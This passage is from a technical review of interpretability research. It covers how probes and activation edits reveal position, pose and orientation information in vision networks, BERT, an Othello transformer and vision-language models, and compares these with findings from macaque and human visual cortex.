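This comparison used overall differences between activation vectors, which mostly reflect the properties that change the activations most. A trained probe might still find what the comparison missed, so the absence of the 360° pattern doesn't mean that a probe for "upright or inverted" would fail on new objects.

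### Why mirror-image views look alike

In AL, a face-selective area of the macaque brain, neurons respond similarly to left and right profiles but differently to a frontal view. *Emergence of brain-like mirror-symmetric viewpoint tuning in convolutional neural networks* (Farzmahdi, Zarco and colleagues, 2024) reports the same pattern in artificial networks and explains how it arises.

They started with AlexNet, a convolutional network trained to classify photographs, and showed it objects from nine categories, each in nine views from 90° left to 90° right. For each layer, they made a nine-by-nine table of the differences between the activations for each pair of views. They then made a second table by swapping one view in each pair for its mirror-image partner, and correlated the two tables. The correlation is high when a layer distinguishes views but treats left and right alike, and near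 zero when it responds equally to all views.

For faces, chairs, airplanes, tools and animals, the index was below 0.1 in the convolutional layers and above 0.6 from the first fully connected layer on. Cars and boats already had high values in the first layer, because their front and back halves are also roughly alike. Fruits and flowers, which lack a clear mirror plane, had low values in every layer. An untrained AlexNet showed no comparable jump.

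The explanation has two steps. Learning to distinguish categories of bilaterally symmetric objects makes the convolutional layers approximately equivariant to reflection, so that mirroring the picture g mirrors the map of activations f(x). The next layer then pools over positions. Any pooling function h that ignores where values are in the map, such as an average, gives

$$h(f(gx)) = h(g\,f(x)) = h(f(x))$$

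For example, suppose a left profile produces the values (5, 2, 1) from left to right across a map. The right profile of a symmetric head is the mirror image of the left one, so it produces (1, 2, 5), and both average 2.67. A frontal view might produce (2, 1, 2), which averages 1.67. After pooling, a probe can distinguish a profile from a frontal view, but not a left profile from a right one.

To test the second step, Farzmahdi and colleagues replaced the first fully connected layer with a plain average over positions, and the index stayed very similar. The effect also appeared in several other convolutional networks but not in a vision transformer.

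This exception fits the mental-rotation results, which all came from transformers. Mason and colleagues also averaged the patch vectors over positions. If reflecting an image had only mirrored its map of patch vectors, a mirrored cube figure would have had the same average as the original figure seen from the mirrored viewpoint. With random viewpoints, no probe could then have told pairs with a mirror image from pairs without one with more than 50% accuracy.

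### Position and pose in visual cortex

Inferior temporal (IT) cortex is a late stage of the ventral stream, the pathway in the primate brain most closely tied to recognising objects. In 2016, Hong, Yamins, Majaj and DiCarlo reported in *Explicit information for category-orthogonal object properties increases along the ventral stream* that IT carries information about an object's position and pose, which many neuroscientists had expected it to discard. According to *Hierarchical optimization predicts plasticity in the macaque inferior temporal cortex*, linear decoders in that study could read an object's position, size and rotation from the IT responses of macaques that had not trained on the task. The decoders' accuracy on each property was correlated with how accurately people judged it.

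The more recent work also compared IT responses in macaques that had been trained to recognise objects with those in untrained macaques. The experimenters fitted linear decoders to the responses, using rendered objects of known position, size and pose. The decoding score for vertical position was 0.10 higher in trained animals (95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.17), an increase of about 20%. Information about size increased too. Recognition training thus improved the code for properties that don't identify the object.

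Scans of human brains give similar results. *Position Information Encoded by Population Activity in Hierarchical Visual Areas* reports that activity in high-level visual areas predicted an object's position about as accurately as activity in low-level ones, especially its horizontal position. Each neuron in a high-level area responds to objects across a large part of the visual field, so its response alone gives little information about position. But an object usually excites many neurons with overlapping regions to different degrees, and the pattern of their responses can be used to locate it. In theory, if the regions that neurons respond to cover the visual field evenly, making them larger need not reduce the total information about position.

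Jagadeesh, Xiao and Livingstone (2024), in *Assessing equivariance in visual neural representations*, looked for a neural code in which rotating any object changes the responses in the same predictable way. They showed one macaque 20 objects from 50 directions each and recorded from 29 inferior temporal (IT) neurons. Linear decoders classified the objects by category and identity with accuracy well above chance, estimated by shuffling the labels.

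They also fitted linear decoders for viewpoint to the activations of standard image networks. These decoders beat chance for most networks when the training set included other views of the test object. They failed for every network when the training set included no views of that object.

This failure has two possible causes. The networks may encode viewpoint differently for each object. The decoder may also fail because viewpoint is partly a matter of convention, and images of an unfamiliar object don't show which side the designer of the 3D model called the front. Predicting the angle between two views of the same object avoids this second problem.

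To test equivariance itself, Jagadeesh and colleagues fitted a separate three-dimensional projection of the neural responses for each object, looking for one in which moving the camera acts like a rotation. The projection predicted the response to one view from the response to another better than it did after they shuffled the views, so the responses had some of the required structure. But a late layer of AlexNet had about as much of this structure, and the raw pixels had more.

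They conclude that IT cortex is unlikely to be the basis of equivariant object perception. This result is tentative because it comes from 29 neurons in one animal, and the test covers only one kind of action matrix. A code that was the same after a half turn, like that of the early layers in the experiment by Bauer and colleagues, would fail the test even if it were exactly equivariant.

### Where the results agree and where they can't be compared

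In all these studies, learning to recognise objects doesn't erase information about position and pose. Networks trained only to name categories retained some pose information, and IT cortex carries position and pose as well as identity. But how much pose information a decoder can recover depends heavily on whether it was trained on that object.

| Study | Same object in training or comparison | New or different object |
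|---|---|---|
| Gopinath and colleagues | Average error under 3° | Not tested |
| Bauer and colleagues | 180° pattern early, weak 360° pattern late | Weak 180° pattern only |
| Jagadeesh and colleagues, networks | Above chance | At chance |
| Wang and colleagues | Not tested | Rough size of the angle between two views |

The scores in the two columns measure different things, so the 3° error and the weak results for new objects don't contradict each other. An SO task for a familiar shape resembles the middle column. Testing whether a network has a code for orientation that applies to any shape would require holding out whole shapes. Even then, the type of rotation would matter, because turning a picture in its plane only moves its contents around, while turning an object in depth reveals some surfaces and hides others. *Emergent Neural Network Mechanisms for Generalization to Objects in Novel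 Orientations* (Cooper, Harari and colleagues, 2021) found that networks recognise objects in new orientations mainly when these are in-plane rotations of familiar orientations.

The results for MAE, a network trained to fill in hidden patches, seem to conflict. Mason and colleagues report that it failed the mental-rotation test at every layer and suggest that this kind of training doesn't capture the necessary geometry. In PoseBench it came close to DINOv2, and it was the best model for 41 of the 125 objects on rendered pictures. But PoseBench compares individual patches, while Mason and colleagues averaged them, which may have removed the local detail MAE needs to fill in missing parts. The tasks also differ, since a network can match similar views of an object without being able to tell the object from its mirror image. Running both tasks on both individual and averaged patch activations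 would show which difference matters.

The best layer for pose also varies between experiments. The middle layers did best in the mental-rotation tests and on PoseBench's renderings, while later layers did best on its photographs. The 360° pattern emerged only at the end of the networks that Bauer and colleagues tested. These experiments used different networks, pictures and measures, so anyone probing a new network for orientation should test every layer.

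## Whether the network uses what a probe can read

Networks trained only to classify objects still keep some information about an object's position and pose. A probe can detect this information but can't show whether the network uses it. Researchers use high probe scores to support three claims, each of which needs evidence beyond the score: that a property is present in the activations, that it is stored there in a simple form, and that the network uses it to produce its output.

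### Presence, form and use

To show that a property is present, a probe has to beat the score that simpler facts about the input would give. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, calls that score the floor and the best score from the full input the ceiling. The useful number is the share of the gap that the probe covers:

$$U = \frac{\text{score} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

Other researchers had fitted probes to a large language model's activations to predict the coordinates of places from their names. For places in New York City, the probe's R² was 0.36, but Garg got 0.33 from the spelling of the names alone. With a ceiling of 1, U is 0.04, so the probe's score is almost no evidence of a city map inside the model. For places around the world, the probe scored 0.91 against a floor of 0.61 from spelling. U is therefore 0.77, which shows that the activations predict location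 much better than spelling alone.

The same arithmetic applies to the Shapes tasks. For SP(C, top left), the number of Cs in the image gives an AUROC of 0.87 without any information about position. A probe that scores 0.90 is only 23% of the way from 0.87 to a perfect score.

A linear probe has to score nearly as well as a stronger one to show that the network encodes a property in a simple form. A low linear score is harder to interpret, because a linear probe might do well with different labels for the same property.

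To show that the network uses a property a probe can read, researchers have to change the activations while the network is running. They alter the part of the activations that the probe found, run the remaining layers, and check whether the output changes as it should if the network relied on the property.

### Removing a property

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, removed a property from a network's activations and measured the damage to its output. If a linear probe has weights w, one can remove the component of the activations h that lies along w:

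$$\tilde h = h - \frac{w \cdot h}{w \cdot w}\,w$$

For example, if a probe has weights (2, −1) and two images have activations (1.5, 0.5) and (0.2, 1.1), the formula changes the activations to (0.5, 1) and (0.48, 0.96). The weighted sum is now zero for both images, so the probe can't distinguish them. A new probe might still find the property along another direction, so Elazar and colleagues trained one, removed its direction too, and repeated this until no linear probe did noticeably better than always guessing the most common label.

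They tested BERT, a language model that predicts the words in a sentence. Before any removal, it got 94% of words right. All figures in the table except the number of directions are percentages.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | After removing as many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 92.3 | 31.8 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
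| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 11.4 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |

The result for parts of speech is convincing, because removing random directions did far less damage than removing the part-of-speech directions. When Elazar and colleagues gave the part-of-speech labels back to the model and retrained its output layer, accuracy recovered to 97.3%. They also conclude that BERT uses grammatical relations, but the evidence for this is much weaker, because the procedure removed 738 of the model's 768 dimensions and removing 738 random ones was almost as harmful.

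A probe can detect the start of a phrase well, but removing this information did no harm when BERT could see the word it had to predict. When the word was hidden, removing a similar property, the end of a phrase, lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, while removing random directions lowered it to 57.3%. Whether a network uses a property can therefore depend on its task.

Removal can also change too much or too little. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, report that the repeated projection makes random changes to the activations as well as removing the property, and that two newer methods, mean projection and LEACE, are more targeted. The repeated projection also removes only what a linear probe can find. Later layers may recover the property from a non-linear combination of activations, so unchanged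 performance doesn't prove that the network ignores it.

*From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) applied a removal test to orientation, but in text-only language models. Deleting the most important spatial latents of a sparse autoencoder lowered accuracy on orientation tasks by 29%, while deleting non-spatial latents had a negligible effect. The test would be easy to interpret in an autoencoder for the Shapes images, because its output is a picture. Removing the directions for SP(C, top left) should spoil a C at the top left of the rebuilt picture without changing the other quarters.

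### Black and white, or mine and yours

Changing a property to a chosen value is a stricter test than removing it, because the change should produce a particular new output rather than general damage. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) contrasts removal with activation patching, which copies activations from a run on one input into a run on another. Patching tests whether the copied information is enough to produce the behaviour.

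The best-known experiments of this kind used the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board, and each move flips the opponent's discs that it traps in a line. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer on 20 million random legal games, written as lists of moves. The network was never given the board, but its top-ranked next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time.

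Li and colleagues then fitted probes to tell whether each square was black, white or empty. Non-linear probes did well and linear ones did poorly, so they concluded that the network's representation of the board was non-linear. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) changed only the labels, marking each disc as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). With these labels, a linear probe was almost perfect. Garg later repeated both comparisons with much less training data for the probes. The table gives the accuracy at the best layer.

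| Labels | Probe | Li and colleagues | Nanda and colleagues | Garg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black, white, empty | Linear | 79.6% | 75.0% | 74.5% |
| Black, white, empty | Non-linear | 98.3% | 98.7% | 89.2% |
| Mine, yours, empty | Linear | – | 99.6% | 98.6% |

The two sets of labels differ by an exclusive-or, which a linear probe can't compute. A disc is black if it is "mine" and black is about to move, or "yours" and white is about to move. A linear probe for black and white can still recognise empty squares, which make up about 47% of all squares. If it got all of these right and guessed the colour of every disc, it would score 47 + 53/2 = 73.5%, close to the accuracies that both Nanda et al. and Garg measured.

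Garg also calculated a baseline accuracy from where and when each player had placed discs, ignoring flips, which are the main rule of the game. This baseline was about 80%, higher than the accuracy of the linear probe for black and white. The linear probe for "mine" and "yours" closed 92% of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score.

To test whether the network used its internal representation of the board, Li and colleagues adjusted the activations until the non-linear probe's output showed one disc flipped. They then compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board, counting both missing and illegal moves as errors. Across 1,000 positions, the average was 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 without the edit. For altered boards that can't occur in a real game, the average was 0.06. Nanda and colleagues got the same effect by adding a multiple of the probe's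 direction for "mine" or "yours" to the activations at every layer, which left an average of 0.10 errors.

These edits show that the board representation affects the moves, but not that every move depends on it. Nanda and colleagues found that in the second half of the game, the network often computed the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where a probe could read the whole board. Editing the board representation still worked in these positions, with an average of 0.112 errors. The researchers suggest that the network has several ways to find a legal move, and that simpler ones may be enough when the board is nearly full.

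Position labels involve a similar choice. If a network stores the upright picture and the number of turns separately, a linear probe may do poorly on "C at the top left of the image" but perfectly on "C at the top left when the picture is upright". For rotated Shapes images, the researcher knows both labels and can fit a probe to each before concluding that the network encodes position non-linearly.

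### Moving an object inside a vision-language model

In *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2026) edited how vision-language models represent an object's position. They pasted objects into each cell of a four-by-four grid and asked a question that named the object. They recorded the activations for the object's name in the language part of the model and subtracted their average over the 16 cells. Averaging the results over many objects gave one location vector for each cell.

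They then used real photographs in which one object was to the left or right of another. In a middle layer, they added the location vector for one side to the activations for an object's name and subtracted the vector for the mirror-image cell. When they chose the vectors to reverse the model's original answer, the answer flipped in a median of about 65% of cases across 11 models. Random vectors of the same length flipped the answer in 29.5% of cases. An edit that only erased the location would make the answers random, which would flip about half of them on a balanced set of questions. The location vectors therefore seem to carry directional information that the models use, although the effect is far less reliable than in Othello.

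These edits changed the activations for words, so they don't show how the model uses the activations of its image encoder. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* describes an edit closer to the encoder, which replaced the left and right strips of patch vectors with strips from a second picture, chosen so that only the order of the colours changed. The paper concludes that both the background patches and the patches showing the objects carry information about order. An edit restricted to an object's own patches could therefore fail even if the model uses the object's position.

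A single failed edit is weak evidence that a network ignores a property, because an edit can also fail if its strength or layer is wrong. *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) describes a network that predicts a taxi's moves through a street grid. To change the network's representation of the taxi's position, the experimenters subtracted a vector for its actual intersection and added one for another intersection. They counted the edit as a success if the network's next move led from the new intersection to the goal. The edit succeeded in 76.5% of 200 scenes when both vectors had strength 1, and in 93% at strength 1.5. Success fell to 49% when they subtracted three times the old vector but added the new one only once. In the text-only models of *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations*, patching in a different spatial state worked best in layers 14 to 18 and had little effect in the final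 layers.

### Rotating the activations instead of the image

Rotation allows a more specific test, because an action matrix predicts what the whole activation vector should become. Let F be all the layers after the one under study. The researcher runs the network on an image x, replaces the activations ψ(x) with ρ(g)ψ(x), and lets the remaining layers finish. If they treat this change as a rotation, the result should match the output for an image that was really rotated:

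$$F(\rho(g)\,\psi(x)) \approx F(\psi(gx))$$

For an autoencoder, one can look at the reconstructed image to see whether it has rotated. To measure the effect numerically, one can use Sun's score for fitted maps, with the network's own later layers as the reader. The reader's output must again change with rotation.

The R² values that Erdogan and Lucic report for their fitted matrix M are calculated by comparing activations, not outputs, so they don't show whether the network uses what a probe can read. The output could be accurate despite a low R², or poor despite a high one.

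Even a successful test wouldn't show that a particular probe had found something the network uses, because M changes the whole vector at once. A narrower version restricts the change to the directions of the four probes for a C's position. If P is the projection onto those directions, the edited activations are

$$h' = h + P(Mh - h)$$

If the network uses these directions only for the C's position, the C in the rebuilt picture should move to the next quarter without turning. Rotating the whole image can't produce that picture, so this result would be strong evidence that the network handles position separately from orientation. A blurred or broken picture would be harder to interpret, because the edit might have produced activations unlike any the decoder was trained on.

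Kang and colleagues ran an experiment close to the first test, using reflections. They ran a model on a photograph and on its mirror image, then copied part of one layer's activations from the mirrored run into the original one. Their score is 0 if the model's answer stays the same and 1 if it matches the answer for the mirrored photograph. Copying the activations at the image patches had a strong effect in early layers that faded later, while copying those at the words had more effect in later layers. Copying only those at the names of the objects had an effect in a narrow band of layers in between. This locates where the model uses left and right, but it doesn't test an action matrix, because the copied activations came from a real mirrored photograph.

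### Equal accuracy with different geometry

The form of a representation includes its geometry, which is the angles and distances between activation vectors. Researchers often summarise this geometry in a similarity matrix, which lists the dot product of the activations for every pair of inputs. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) shows that this matrix can change while accuracy stays exactly the same.

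Their simplest example has four neurons that respond to a direction θ. The neurons' preferred directions are 90° apart, starting at an angle φ. Each neuron's response is the cosine of the difference between θ and its preferred direction, or zero if the cosine is negative. The table shows what happens as all four preferred directions turn together.

| φ | Activations for θ = 0° | Activations for θ = 90° | Dot product |
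|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0, 0) | 0 |
| 15° | (0.97, 0, 0, 0.26) | (0.26, 0.97, 0, 0) | 0.25 |
| 30° | (0.87, 0, 0, 0.50) | (0.50, 0.87, 0, 0) | 0.43 |
| 45° | (0.71, 0, 0, 0.71) | (0.71, 0.71, 0, 0) | 0.50 |

A linear readout recovers θ perfectly both at φ = 0°, where each of the four main directions has its own neuron, and at φ = 45°, where every neuron responds to two of them. Neuron 1 minus neuron 3 equals cos(θ − φ), and neuron 2 minus neuron 4 equals sin(θ − φ). These are the coordinates of a point at the angle θ − φ, and rotating that point by φ moves it to the angle θ.

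Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth prove a general version. Changing φ only changes which input produces which activation vector, so if all rotations are equally common and the task respects the symmetry, the average error stays the same once the readout rotates with the neurons. If rotation doesn't change the correct answer, the readout doesn't need to change either.

The proof doesn't cover tasks that break the symmetry, and such tasks can reveal the geometry. Suppose the inputs are only the four main directions. Linear probes can then perfectly solve all four tasks of the form "is it pointing right?" for every φ. A linear probe can also solve "is it pointing sideways or vertically?" at φ = 0°, but not at 45°, where the broader responses recreate the exclusive-or problem. This fifth task can therefore distinguish quite different geometries that all allow perfect scores on the other four.

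This example causes no trouble when the only rotations are quarter turns, because changing φ by 90° only renumbers the neurons and leaves the similarity matrix unchanged. A symmetry transformation leaves the similarity matrix unchanged exactly when an orthogonal action matrix describes its effect on the activations. The problem therefore matters most for finer rotations, or for networks without such an action matrix.

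The effect also occurs in trained networks. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth trained 1,000 small autoencoders on 180 rotated versions of one handwritten Japanese character. The similarity between activations for views 25° apart depended on the angle φ that each network had reached in training (correlation 0.76), but the reconstruction error didn't (0.03). More neurons with equally broad responses make the effect smaller. In the toy model, the largest change in similarity falls from 0.5 with four neurons to 0.10 with eight. But training can undo this advantage. In one run, 15 neurons ended up with only four preferred directions between them.

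Two networks with equal probe scores may therefore have different geometries, and this difference doesn't mean that either network can do something the other can't.

### Which property belongs to which shape

Separate signals for shape, position and orientation don't show which shape has which position and orientation. Keeping track of these matches is called binding, and a probe can miss it even when the network does it. Suppose one patch vector is the sum of vectors for the letter L and "left", and another is the sum of vectors for T and "right". Each patch binds a letter to a place. But if a researcher averages the patches before fitting a probe, their average is (L + T + left + right)/2, which stays the same when the letters swap places.

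A single vector can preserve binding if it encodes products instead of sums. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, tested this idea on the Othello network. Their probe learns a vector r for each square and a vector f for each possible content (mine, yours or empty). It also learns to turn the activations into a binding matrix B, which ideally is the sum of the products r fᵀ for all the squares and their contents. To ask whether a square s has content c, it computes

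$$r_s^{\top} B\, f_c$$

In a picture with two places and two letters, let the vectors for left and right be (1, 0) and (0, 1), and use the same pair for L and T. With L on the left and T on the right, or the other way round, the binding matrices are

$$B_{\text{LT}} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} \qquad B_{\text{TL}} = \begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The score for "L on the left" is the top-left entry, which is 1 for the first arrangement and 0 for the second.

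On the Othello network, this probe reached 99% accuracy with 56,582 weights, compared with 98,304 for separate linear probes. A general-purpose compression of the linear probes to the same size reached only 85%, so the reduction in weights comes from the shared structure of squares and contents. When Lee and colleagues edited B to change the contents of one or several squares, the network's predicted moves had almost no errors. They don't claim that the network computes such products. The ordinary linear directions for each square and content already bind the two, and edits along those directions worked just as well.

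For the Shapes images, SPO tasks can test binding if each shape rotates separately, but a good average score isn't enough to show binding. On the SPO tasks for a C, a probe that only combined the SP and SO answers would get an F1 score of 0.88, because few images contain two Cs in different orientations.

A better test uses matched pairs of images. In one image, the C at the top left opens to the right and the C at the bottom left opens upwards. In the other, the two orientations are swapped and everything else stays the same. All S, SP and SO answers are the same for both images, so a probe that uses only those answers gives both the same score. If the probe consistently gives the correct image the higher score, the activations must link orientation to position.

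The same pairs can be used to test whether an autoencoder uses the link between orientation and position. The researcher subtracts the directions for the two original pairings of orientation and position and adds the directions for the swapped pairings. If the network uses the link, the two Cs in the rebuilt picture should swap orientations, and the shapes in the right-hand quarters should not change.
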